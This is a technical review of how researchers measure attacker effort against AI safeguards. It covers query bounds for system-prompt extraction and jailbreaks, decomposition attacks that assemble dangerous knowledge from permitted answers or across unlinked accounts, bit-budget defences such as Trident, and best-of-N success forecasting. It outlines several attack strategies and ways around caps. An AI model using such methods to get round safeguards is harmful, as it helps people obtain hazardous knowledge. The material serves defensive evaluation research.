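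Two signals with the same leakage can require very different numbers of queries, depending on how the attacker uses them. Suppose each reply has a 10% chance of revealing T and otherwise contains nothing useful. This signal also leaks 0.1 bits. An attacker who waits for a useful reply, and guesses if none arrives, needs 38 queries for a 1% error rate. An attacker who instead turns every reply into a yes/no vote, guessing when the reply is empty, needs over 500. Richter and colleagues find that, in general, the number of replies that suffices grows as 1/I when the attacker tracks the strength of each piece of evidence, but as 1/I² when the attacker only counts votes.

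Pensia and colleagues show that the number of queries needed also depends on the prior probability of each hypothesis. One of their examples can be applied to testing a safeguard that either never fails or fails on 1% of tests. Suppose the tester wants to be wrong at most one time in a thousand. If the safeguard had a 1% chance of being flawed before testing, 230 tests without a failure are enough to conclude that it is sound. If it had a 99% chance of being flawed, the tester needs 687.

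When the outcome is rare and the goal is a modest improvement over always guessing the likelier answer, Pensia and colleagues prove that the number of replies needed is within a constant factor of the initial entropy divided by I. The corrected minimum has the same form, so in this range it is a good estimate of the number of queries needed as well as a valid lower bound.

### Stopping early and choosing queries

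The proof of the second theorem uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After every reply, the tester updates the odds between the two explanations and stops when they reach a chosen level, such as 99 to 1, so the test ends sooner when the evidence is clear.

For the noisy coin signal, each reply moves the log odds by 1.11 bits towards one of the two answers. Since 68.4% of replies favour the correct answer, the log odds move towards it by an average of 0.41 bits per reply. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 6.63 bits, so reaching them takes an average of about 6.63/0.41, or 16, queries, which matches the number found earlier.

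This average movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Kaneko and Baldwin confuse it with mutual information. In their main text, they define I as the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions between the distributions, while in an appendix they use only one of them. For the noisy coin signal, both definitions give 0.41 bits when the true leakage is 0.1 bits. The correct calculation compares each distribution with the mixture of the two, not with the other distribution. For a perfect signal, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, but the leakage is only 1 bit.

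Richter and colleagues' result confirms that the number of queries in the second theorem is still enough. But the claim that this number matches a true minimum is wrong, because the test used in the proof can need far fewer queries.

Real attackers can also choose what to ask and may have many possibilities to consider. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) study this more general problem in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*. They build on a two-phase method from communication theory. The first phase narrows K possibilities down to one likely candidate, and the number of queries it needs grows with log K. The second phase confirms the candidate, and the number of queries it needs grows with log(1/ε). Kaneko and Baldwin's formula includes only the second phase, although the first usually needs many more queries when the secret is long.

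### Recovering a long secret

The approach is sound when the attacker wants to recover a long secret. Suppose a system prompt contains 1,000 bits of information that the attacker doesn't know, and each query leaks half a bit. The formula for K equally likely values then requires at least

(0.99 × 1,000 − 1) / 0.5 = 1,978 queries

for a 1% chance of error. The simpler formula, log₂(1/ε)/I, gives 13.3. That is also a valid minimum for so long a secret, but it is too low by a factor of about 150 and would make a well-protected prompt look almost defenceless.

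An ordinary system prompt may hold much less information than its length suggests, because attackers know what such prompts usually look like. An attacker may also succeed without recovering every word. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (Duchi, 2013) extends Fano's inequality to estimates that only have to be close, so the attacker doesn't have to distinguish between texts that would all count as success. If 2²⁰⁰ different texts would be close enough to the original, the attacker has to resolve about 800 bits of uncertainty instead of 1,000, and the minimum falls to roughly 1,580 queries. This adjustment is relevant to Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, which accepted texts with a similarity score of 0.80.

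When attackers adapt, the value of I must account for what they learned from earlier queries. Suppose a service has 1,024 numbered drawers, one of which contains a 1,000-bit text. An attacker can ask for the number of the right drawer, which reveals 10 bits, or open a drawer of their choice, which at first leaks about 1 bit on average because the choice is nearly always wrong. Setting I to 10 bits, the larger of these two amounts, gives a minimum of about 100 queries, but an attacker who asks for the number and then opens that drawer needs only two.

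The first theorem's treatment of adaptive attacks has this second gap because it defines I by what a query reveals to an attacker who knows nothing yet. Kaneko and Baldwin avoid the problem in their formula for long secrets by assuming that all replies come independently from the same distribution once the secret is fixed, but this excludes attackers who change their queries as they learn. To cover them, I must be defined as the most that any query could reveal at any stage of the attack.

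### Knowing the outcome and finding an input that works

The proof counts an error only when the attacker guesses T incorrectly, but an attacker who wants a jailbreak mainly wants a prompt that works. Someone who correctly predicts that the model will refuse has made no error and still has no jailbreak. The theorem also treats T as one fixed fact that the attacker studies over many queries, whereas every new prompt has its own outcome.

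A better choice of T would be the identity of an input that works. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 candidate prompts works and the attacker wants to identify it with 99% confidence. A bare refusal rules out one candidate and leaks 0.011 bits on average. The formula for long secrets gives a minimum of 797 queries, and the attacker needs 1,013. If each reply instead let the attacker rule out half of the remaining candidates, it would leak 1 bit. The minimum would be 9 queries, and the attacker would need 10. Leakage predicts the attacker's effort well here because it measures progress towards a working prompt.

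In all three tasks, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how much information the replies carried about a success label. Even when the attacker was trying to recover a hidden text, they did not estimate how many bits of the text each reply revealed. The experiments therefore do not test the only sound version of the formula.

### Could success rates alone explain the slope?

An attacker who learns nothing from the replies could also produce a slope close to −1, so the slope is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. If each try succeeds independently with probability s, the attacker needs 1/s tries on average. When success is rare, each query also leaks less information. The table assumes a signal that matches the outcome of a try 90% of the time.

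| Chance that a try works | Average number of tries | Leakage per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0025 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.025 bits |
| 1 in 30 | 30 | 0.079 bits |

On logarithmic scales, the best-fit line through these three points has a slope of −1.02, within the range Kaneko and Baldwin report for adaptive attacks. With a perfect signal, the slope is −1.20.

Success rates are an especially plausible explanation for the jailbreak results. A moderation service determined from the reply whether each jailbreak had worked, so the text of the answer already determined T, and token probabilities and reasoning could not add information about it. If the true leakage rose when the model showed more, the success rate must have changed. Otherwise, the estimation method had missed information that was already in the answer.

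The size of the reported increase is also puzzling. According to Kaneko and Baldwin, showing reasoning or token probabilities adds about 0.5 bits per query. A yes/no outcome can carry 0.5 bits only if success and failure are each at least 11% likely. At 11%, success would take about nine tries on average if the tries were independent. An attack that succeeds once in 30 tries can leak at most 0.21 bits per try about its outcome. The figures could still be compatible if successes were more common in the data used for the estimates than in the attacks themselves.

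The flat slopes of the fixed attack do not rule out this explanation. The fixed attack does not use token probabilities, so its query count stays the same when a service starts to show them, even if the estimated leakage changes. The theory of testing also does not predict such a contrast between fixed and adaptive methods. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) finds that the effort both require grows with the logarithm of the penalty for a mistake, and that adapting changes only the multiplier.

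The adaptive attacks may still have used the extra information. They were designed to, and they needed fewer queries when they had more of it. But we can't tell from the slope whether an attacker learns from hints or simply succeeds more often. An experiment could test this by changing what the service shows while keeping the success rate of each try the same.

### Underestimated leakage

Nobody can calculate I directly for a language model, because the number of possible replies is too large. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it by training small neural networks to tell real pairs of replies and outcomes from mismatched ones. The better a network can do this, the more information the replies must contain about the outcomes. Kaneko and Baldwin used three versions of this method and took the highest estimate.

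Each version gives a lower bound on leakage, apart from sampling error, because the network may miss patterns that a better one would find. Kaneko and Baldwin call their estimate conservative, which is fair if the aim is to avoid exaggerating the leak. But the minimum number of queries an attacker needs has leakage in its denominator, so underestimating leakage makes that minimum too high, and a provider who relies on it could allow too many queries.

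If the 1,000-bit system prompt leaks 0.5 bits per query but the estimate is 0.1, the calculated minimum is 9,890 queries instead of 1,978. A limit of 5,000 queries would then look safe but might not be. A provider needs an upper bound on leakage, which these methods don't supply.

### Showing reasoning and token probabilities

The measured query counts don't depend on the theorem. In these experiments, adaptive attacks needed about a tenth as many queries when the service showed token probabilities, and fewer still when it showed reasoning. This is a reason to treat showing either one as a security decision. The results are weaker evidence of how much a particular service would gain by hiding this information, because they cover only two adaptive methods and rely on a moderation service to judge what counts as harmful.

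DeepSeek-R1 produces reasoning by design, but GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models did so because the researchers asked them to think step by step. That request can change the models' answers as well as show the attacker their reasoning. Some of the drop in queries for these models may therefore come from the change in behaviour, which hiding the reasoning would not undo.

Kaneko and Baldwin also varied the randomness of the replies. Less randomness reduced the estimated leakage and increased the number of queries needed. Kaneko and Baldwin describe the increase in effort as exponential, but a slope of −1 means that halving the leakage only doubles the number of queries. MBZUAI notes that less random replies can also be more repetitive.

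Researchers at MBZUAI suggest that providers who want to show users more information can compensate by limiting the number of queries. If a service leaks I bits per query and allows N queries an hour, the attacker gains at most N·I bits an hour. This works for a long secret if I is a true maximum. At half a bit per query and 100 queries an hour, a 1,000-bit secret prompt is safe for about 20 hours, or two hours if the attacker has ten accounts. There is no such safe period for a jailbreak, because the first attempt may work.

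## Dangerous knowledge assembled from permitted answers

Attackers don't always need a jailbreak. Someone who wants to defraud elderly people could ask a model which scams are common and, in a separate conversation, how to win a person's trust. It is reasonable to answer both questions, because carers and worried relatives ask them too. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, David Glukhov and colleagues call an attacker who works this way an inferential adversary.

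A jailbreaker succeeds when the model produces an output from a forbidden set, so a tester can check each reply and count the successes. An inferential adversary succeeds by becoming more confident in a forbidden conclusion, which can happen even when every reply is acceptable and the count is therefore zero. The count can also overstate what an attacker gains, because it includes jailbreaks that only repeat what the attacker already knew.

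### Impermissible information leakage

Suppose a forbidden question has one correct answer. Let p be the probability the attacker gives that answer before talking to the model, and p′ the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage as

p′ · log(p′/p).

The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The logarithm alone would give 3.17 bits both for a rise from 10% to 90% and for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although the second attacker still considers the answer very unlikely. Multiplying by p′ gives 2.85 bits in the first case and 0.03 in the second. If a question has several forbidden answers, the measure sums their terms. It differs from mutual information in leaving out harmless answers.

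### The original evaluation

Glukhov and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. They used a small language model as the attacker and recorded its confidence in each option before and after up to six exchanges with a larger model protected by filters. For comparison, they also had the small model use PAIR, an automated jailbreak method.

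An October 2024 preprint of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* gives the average leakage from its target, Llama 3.1 70B, for 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter had flagged.

| Attacker's model | Subject | Permitted questions | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

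Permitted questions leaked more in every row, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). They also set off the filters less often. The preprint doesn't give the base of the logarithm, so the figures can rank the two methods but can't be read as bits.

The final version, published in 2025, uses 744 questions, four target models and three attacker models. Permitted questions again leaked more information on average, and they worked even against a target trained to forget hazardous knowledge. The method often failed on questions about a single fact, which can't be broken into smaller questions, and on questions that make sense only with a long passage of context.

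The experts behind WMDP did not consider its questions dangerous in themselves, which is a weakness of this evaluation. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of such questions without refusing, so an attacker could have asked those models directly.

### Results on newer models

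Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder set of 50 biology questions. They kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong, that Claude models refused, and that several less restricted models answered the same way. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. Jailbreaks raised this to 18.7% at best, while two versions of the indirect method reached 45% and 51% with at most 12 calls to GPT-5 per question. Guessing accounts for part of these scores, and agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than expert review.

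The indirect method had no such advantage against models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Jailbreaks raised this to 89%, compared with 82% for the better indirect version. Strong refusal training may therefore push attackers towards permitted questions, which a count of jailbreaks does not include.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, split each of 600 harmful aims into five harmless-looking questions and put them to eight models. The models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 refused 2% outright and another 19% in part, but a partial refusal can still contain useful fragments. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models' answers, once combined, were often more useful for the harmful aim. This finding relies on the judgments of four language models.

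Liao and colleagues also prove a theorem about the risk that someone can combine a model's answers into something forbidden. It compares this risk with the risk from a perfect imitation of the training data. The two differ by at most

√(k·Δ/2)

where k is the number of questions and Δ is the model's excess loss per answer, a measure of how far it falls short of perfect imitation. The unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. For five questions, the theorem is informative only if Δ is below 0.4 nats. An excess of just 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token answer, and the theorem then allows any risk from 0 to 100%. The comparison of model sizes is better evidence than the theorem.

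### Capping the leakage

Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence called information censorship. The provider sets a cap, ε, and alters the model's replies so that the average leakage per reply stays below ε for every question and for every attacker in a specified set.

One way to do this is randomised response, which statisticians developed to protect people who answer sensitive surveys. The provider returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. The choice is random, so an empty reply reveals nothing. If the most revealing question leaks w bits on average, the provider sets

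t = ε/w

or t = 1 if w is already below the cap. With w at 2 bits and a cap of 0.1, users get a real answer one time in 20.

Glukhov and colleagues limit the total information leaked over N replies to N·ε, where ε is the cap on each reply, plus a term for how the replies depend on each other once the correct answer is fixed. That term can be the largest part, and capping single replies does not control it. Suppose one reply contains a random number and another contains a secret number minus the random one. Either reply alone reveals nothing about the secret, but together they reveal all of it.

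They say that the extra term disappears when the replies are independent given the correct answer. A new calculation shows that the limit can fail even then. Suppose a question has one dangerous answer, with probability 1/2, and two harmless ones, A and B, with probability 1/4 each. The attacker asks two yes/no questions. If A is true, both replies are yes, and if B is true, both are no. If the dangerous answer is true, each reply is yes or no at random. One reply leaves the probability of the dangerous answer at exactly 1/2, so it leaks nothing. Two replies that disagree prove that the dangerous answer is true. The pair leaks 0.10 bits on average, while the theorem's limit is zero.

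The error is in the last step of the proof, which adds up probabilities over the forbidden answers as if no other answers existed. The limit does hold for ordinary mutual information. A provider who wants caps that can be added together must therefore also count progress towards harmless answers, which the new measure was meant to avoid.

### A task that needs 40 bits

Suppose a harmful task depends on picking the right one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely options, so the attacker lacks 40 bits. The provider caps mutual information at 0.1 bits per reply, however much the attacker has already learned. Getting all 40 bits then takes at least

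40 / 0.1 = 400 replies.

At 20 replies a day, collecting 400 replies takes one account 20 days and ten accounts two days. If the provider closes each account after 100 replies, a single account gets at most 10 bits, but four accounts may be enough. An attacker who splits the work between two providers with the same cap needs only 200 replies from each, and neither provider can see that the total has reached 40 bits. If another model without a cap supplies 30 of the bits, the remaining 10 take as few as 100 replies.

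The minimum of 400 replies applies only to an attacker who must be certain of getting the whole answer. Under randomised response, a provider could meet the 0.1-bit cap by giving the complete 40-bit answer one time in 400. An attacker who keeps asking would then have a 50% chance of getting it within 277 replies, and might get it in the first. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best possible chance of guessing a secret within a given information budget. By that formula, 40 replies, which convey at most 4 bits on average, could give the attacker up to an 11% chance of knowing the whole answer.

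To enforce a limit on the total, a provider must be able to tell which accounts belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who spread their requests over accounts that the provider cannot connect. In their study, a hypothetical defender who knew which accounts shared answers could stop every attack without blocking any legitimate request.

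Without that knowledge, the result depends on how legitimate users behave. If they keep stable accounts, a provider can treat new ones with suspicion. But if everyone uses new accounts that look alike, the provider can't stop attacks without also blocking ordinary users. In one test set, 91 harmful tasks required 365 pieces of help, and for each piece, one legitimate user made the same request. Even an ideal defender had to block 25% of the legitimate requests to stop every attack. By Sun and colleagues' formula, blocking only 1% leaves the attacker with a 96% chance of succeeding at the least protected task on the first try.

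### The cost to legitimate users

Assuming that empty replies are worthless, randomised response reduces usefulness to a fraction t of its normal level. At t = 5%, a legitimate user gets, on average, 5% of the normal value from each request to which the provider applies it. The user could repeat the request to try to get an answer, but an attacker could do the same.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for any mechanism that meets the cap. The information a legitimate user gains is at most

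ε + R + S

where R is what the user would still not know after learning the answer to the dangerous question, and S is what the replies reveal about harmless answers to that question. The limit applies for every dangerous question and every attacker considered, so the lowest total counts.

For example, a safety inspector and a saboteur may both want to know which of 1,024 possible faults a machine has, which takes 10 bits of information. If every possible answer is dangerous, R and S are both zero, and with a cap of 0.1 the inspector can learn at most 0.1 bits. But if a user's question is unrelated to anything dangerous, R equals the amount of information the user wants, and the theorem implies no loss. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably sacrifice usefulness for benign users. Their proof supports this where legitimate and dangerous questions overlap, as they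 often do in biology and computer security.

### Choosing what to count

To set a cap, someone has to list the dangerous questions and their forbidden answers, and estimate what attackers already believe. Because that estimate is difficult to make, Glukhov and colleagues require the cap to hold for the worst case in a collection of possible attackers, so the choice of collection matters a great deal.

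The proofs average over the answers the attacker expects. If an attacker gives the dangerous answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, a model that always tells the truth leaks only about 0.01 bits on average, because the attacker expects the truth to be harmless 999 times out of 1,000. A cap of 0.1 bits would therefore let the model reveal the dangerous answer. If the attacker has already raised that probability to 50%, the same model leaks 0.5 bits and exceeds the cap. A provider who considers only novices could therefore approve a model that gives the decisive answer.

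Probabilities are also harder to measure with free text. Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so they could read probabilities directly from the attacker's model. But a real attacker is a person whose beliefs nobody can read, and free-text questions have no fixed list of possible answers. They also acknowledge that the most revealing combination of questions becomes harder to find as the number of questions grows.

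An upper limit on the information in free text is easy to calculate but usually far too high. *L3M* (2026), a design for software agents, allows a system to count the information in each message as the message's length in any lossless encoding. A reply of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would count as 8,000 bits, 200 times what the attacker in the 40-bit example needs.

### Bit budgets in working systems

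Yuan and colleagues get a tighter limit on free text by controlling how the system writes it. To protect a user's private document from a cloud provider, a small model on the user's device reads the document, and a large cloud model helps with the answer without seeing it. For each token, the device compares its own probabilities with a public reference built from the cloud model's replies. The further the document shifts the probabilities, the more of the answer's budget the token uses. When the budget runs out, the document can no longer influence the text.

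In tests on school mathematics problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, the smallest local model solved 41% alone and 83% with the cloud model's help when no budget was set. With budgets of 16 nats (23 bits) or less, accuracy stayed close to the cloud model's accuracy without the numbers, so the limit removed most of the benefit. Yet even a budget of 4 nats allows up to a 34% chance of guessing a six-digit code. Budgets also add up over several answers about the same document.

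Applying this method to dangerous knowledge would require a comparable reference, perhaps a model that never learned the dangerous material. Yuan and colleagues did not test that.

The security system *Trident* (2026) uses a bit budget for a different purpose, to protect AI agents from outsiders who hide instructions in emails or web pages. The model that plans the agent's actions never reads this untrusted text. A separate model reads it and answers questions that have a fixed list of possible replies. Each answer uses a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, so a yes/no answer uses 1 bit and a choice among three suppliers uses 1.58. The planning model can pass on free text but can't read it.

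The administrator sets one budget for these answers and another for feedback, such as whether an action failed. If the two budgets total B bits, an outsider can steer the agent into at most 2ᴮ different courses of action, with the model's randomness and the user's decisions held fixed. This guarantee has machine-checked proofs.

On a test set of 45 tasks, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. The researchers deliberately set the budgets too high to have any effect, so the low attack success rates came from the sealed text, fixed rules about permitted actions, and user approval. When a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on these tasks succeeded, even without a budget.

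The researchers then replayed the recorded runs to estimate the effect of a 32-bit cap on each budget. The attack success rate here is the share of attempts that succeed, assuming the user approves everything.

| Model | Effect on tasks completed under attack | Effect on attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Fell from 54.2% to 49.0% | Fell from 4.1% to 3.1% |
| Three other models | Fell by 8 to 15 percentage points | Fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%, from 3.4% to 4.8% |

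The cap therefore stopped some attacks but also many legitimate tasks. The replay gives only a rough estimate of the cap's effect, since an agent that could track its remaining budget might have planned differently.

*Trident* shows that a working agent can keep an account in bits when the possible answers are few and known in advance. However, the total is a poor measure of harm. A combined budget of 24 bits allows almost 17 million courses of action, all of which could be harmless. A budget of 1 bit allows only two, but *Trident* acknowledges that a single bit can select a harmful action if the rules permit it.

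## How attack success grows with the attacker's budget

Most testers of safeguards measure attacker effort in attempts rather than bits, and the success rate they report depends heavily on how many attempts they allow. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one against the same model. The study drew 392 replies per request for the new method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but drew only one reply per request for the older method. Even an attack that works on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

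Repeating a request unchanged can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the randomness of its replies set high. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one reply as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts, the best method reached 88% on the same model and most stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

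A curve of attack success against the number of attempts, N, is more informative than a single success rate. For each N, it gives the share of requests for which at least one of the N attempts gets past the safeguards.

### Equal and unequal requests

Suppose every attempt on every request has the same chance p of working, and attempts are independent. A request survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the share broken is

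1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at 1%, 100 attempts break 63% of requests and 1,000 break practically all of them.

Real requests differ in difficulty. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. Researchers often model such variation by assuming that p, the chance of success, follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). A small α means that many requests have a p close to zero.

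The curve follows from what each failure reveals. A request that has already resisted j attempts is probably one of the harder ones, and under a Beta distribution the chance that the next attempt breaks it is only

α / (α + β + j).

To get the share still unbroken after N attempts, multiply together the chances of surviving each one. For large N, the product is close to

C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The power of N appears because the chances of breaking a request shrink roughly as α/j, and the sum of 1/j up to N grows like log N.

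The table compares equal requests with requests whose success chances follow Beta(0.1, 9.9). The average chance per attempt is 1% in both cases.

| Attempts per request | Broken if all requests are alike | Broken under Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 50% |

Under this Beta distribution, half of the requests have a success chance below about 1 in 16,000. Halving the share of requests that remain unbroken takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or 1,024 times as many when α is 0.1 and four times as many when α is 0.5.

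In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied records of repeated attacks on several commercial and open models with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that all attempts fail shrank exponentially, as the formula for a fixed success chance p per attempt predicts. Averaged over all requests, this chance usually followed a power law instead. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of success chances near zero behaves like p^(b−1), so the Beta distribution is only one of many that produce the pattern. Llama 3 8B was an exception, since the attack broke every request within the budget and there were too few very hard requests to slow the average's decline to a power law.

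An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows that attacks with the same success rate on a single try can have different success rates over many tries. They asked two Llama 2 models 100 harmful questions under 49 settings that control the randomness of replies, and drew 49 replies per question under each setting. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings. But with more randomness, many questions that had almost no chance of success gained a small one, so the share of questions with at least one success in 49 replies rose.

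Under a Beta distribution, no request has a success chance of exactly zero, so the predicted curve always approaches 100%. If a tenth of the requests would never succeed, the real curve would level off at 90%. A test with 100 attempts per request can't distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a million.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Measuring how attack success grows over 1,000 attempts on each of 159 requests takes up to 159,000 attempts for each combination of attack and model. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted the result from 100 attempts per request. They tested 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges that scored the replies.

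Their method estimates α and β from the number of successes on each request. If s(n) is the share of requests broken after n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is

s(N) = 1 − (1 − s(n)) · (n/N)^α.

In the Beta example above, 22% after 100 attempts gives a prediction of 38% after 1,000, close to the true 37%.

The Beta method's average error across the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. This error arises because the simpler method counts a request as unbreakable if all 100 attempts on it failed. For one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, 1,000 attempts per request broke 92.6% of requests. The simpler method predicted 77.2% and the Beta method 89.4%.

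The Beta predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to 6 points, so a developer shouldn't treat them as cautious estimates. Feng and colleagues also treat the judge's verdicts as correct, so the predictions are for the success rate based on those verdicts. Changing only the judge moved the measured success rate after 1,000 attempts by up to about 10 points, several times the average prediction error.

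The ranking of attacks can change with the budget. With one attempt each, a model trained to write attack text was more successful against GPT-4.1 mini than random changes to the letters of a request. By 15 attempts, the random changes were more successful.

Feng and colleagues also rearrange the formula to estimate how many attempts it takes to break 95% of requests. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They write that risk grows quickly when α is small, so a modest budget may be enough. This misreads α, because a small α in their formula makes the unbroken share shrink slowly.

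Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fitted a Beta distribution to the counts of successes. They checked their predictions against 10,000 real attempts at each harmful request, mathematics problem and programming problem. Their method was more accurate than fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

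Straight lines fail partly because the early part of a curve may be a poor guide to the rest. Suppose most requests break quickly but a few take many more attempts, so that the share still unbroken after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.1. On log-log axes, a line through the values for 1 and 10 attempts predicts that only 0.08% of requests remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 4%.

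Kazdan and colleagues recommend using most test attempts on the hardest requests, because these determine the success curve at large budgets. But their data could not measure success rates below 1 in 10,000, and they note that AI companies need forecasts for budgets several orders of magnitude larger.

### Predicting the worst prompt

An attacker with one harmful aim can also try thousands of different prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how well the most effective of these prompts will work. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. Even a probability far below 1% can matter when there are many prompts.

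Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, which describes the highest values in large samples. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores from the test. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. On this line, −log p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

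Suppose the best of 100 prompts works one time in 10,000, and the best of 1,000 works one time in 1,000. Then −ln p, where p is the best prompt's success rate, falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase in prompts also cuts −ln p by a quarter, the best of 10,000 prompts works about one time in 180 and the best of 100,000 about one time in 50.

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a loose standard, since it is the difference between a prompt that works one time in 100 and one that works one time in ten.

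These tests mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate from token probabilities but excludes other wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The forecasts in that test were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

The risk also depends on prompts other than the worst one. If 10,000 prompts each work one time in 10,000, an attacker who sends each of them once has a 63% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one success across all prompts, using the whole range of elicitation probabilities.

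Both approaches assume that later attempts resemble those in the test. The Beta method requires the same kinds of requests and the same attack, and the extreme-value method requires later prompts to come from the same source as the test prompts. With only ten data points, the extreme-value forecast also depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real traffic after release.

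### What single-number summaries hide

If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs an average of 100 attempts per success at any budget. If the chance instead varies across requests according to a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, which also has a mean of 1%, the average depends on when the attacker gives up. An attacker who tries each request once makes 100 attempts for each request broken. One who stops at the first success or after 100 attempts makes about 390, and raising the limit to 10,000 increases this to about 11,000. With no limit, the average number of attempts needed to break a request is infinite whenever α, the distribution's first parameter, is 1 or less, because the hardest requests dominate the average.

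Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise a curve by the computation an attack needs to break half of the requests. If the attack doesn't break half within ten queries, they record infinity. In their main results, those recorded as infinity include success rates from 15% to 42%. The measure also leaves out everything after the halfway point. Under one attack, for example, extra safety training raised the computation needed to break half of the requests from 31 trillion to 45 trillion operations, but it also cut the share broken within ten queries from 98% to 75%.

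The cost-aware success rate in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* gives each success a score of

1 − c · (K/M)²

where K is the number of queries after the first, M is the maximum allowed, and c is 0.2. Failures score zero. A success on the last permitted query therefore still scores 0.8, and one halfway through scores 0.95. An attack that breaks 80% of requests but always uses the full budget gets 64%, the same as one that breaks 64% on the first query. The score also depends on the limit. Ten extra queries cost a fifth of the score if ten is the maximum, but only 0.2% if the maximum is 100.

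On three small open models, the discount lowered one iterative attack's success rates by 7.0 to 8.7 points. It lowered the rates for another attack, PAIR, from 17%, 31% and 60% to 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Every PAIR run used all 20 steps, so the discount multiplied each rate by exactly 0.8 and added no information.

The penalty exists because every extra query gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. If the provider detected 1% of queries, a success after 100 undetected queries would be weighted at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That discount would have a clear meaning, but it requires a measured detection rate, which the paper does not have.

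### Survival analysis

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, with the first jailbreak in place of death and the number of strategies tried in place of time. An automated attacker tries to get AI agents to carry out 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. It has up to ten strategies per prompt and ten conversational turns per strategy.

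A discovery curve shows the share of prompts for which some strategy has worked so far. Talokar and colleagues draw it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which can include cases that end before the event happens. In their study, every run ended either with a jailbreak or at the ten-strategy limit, so the method gives the same curve as a running count.

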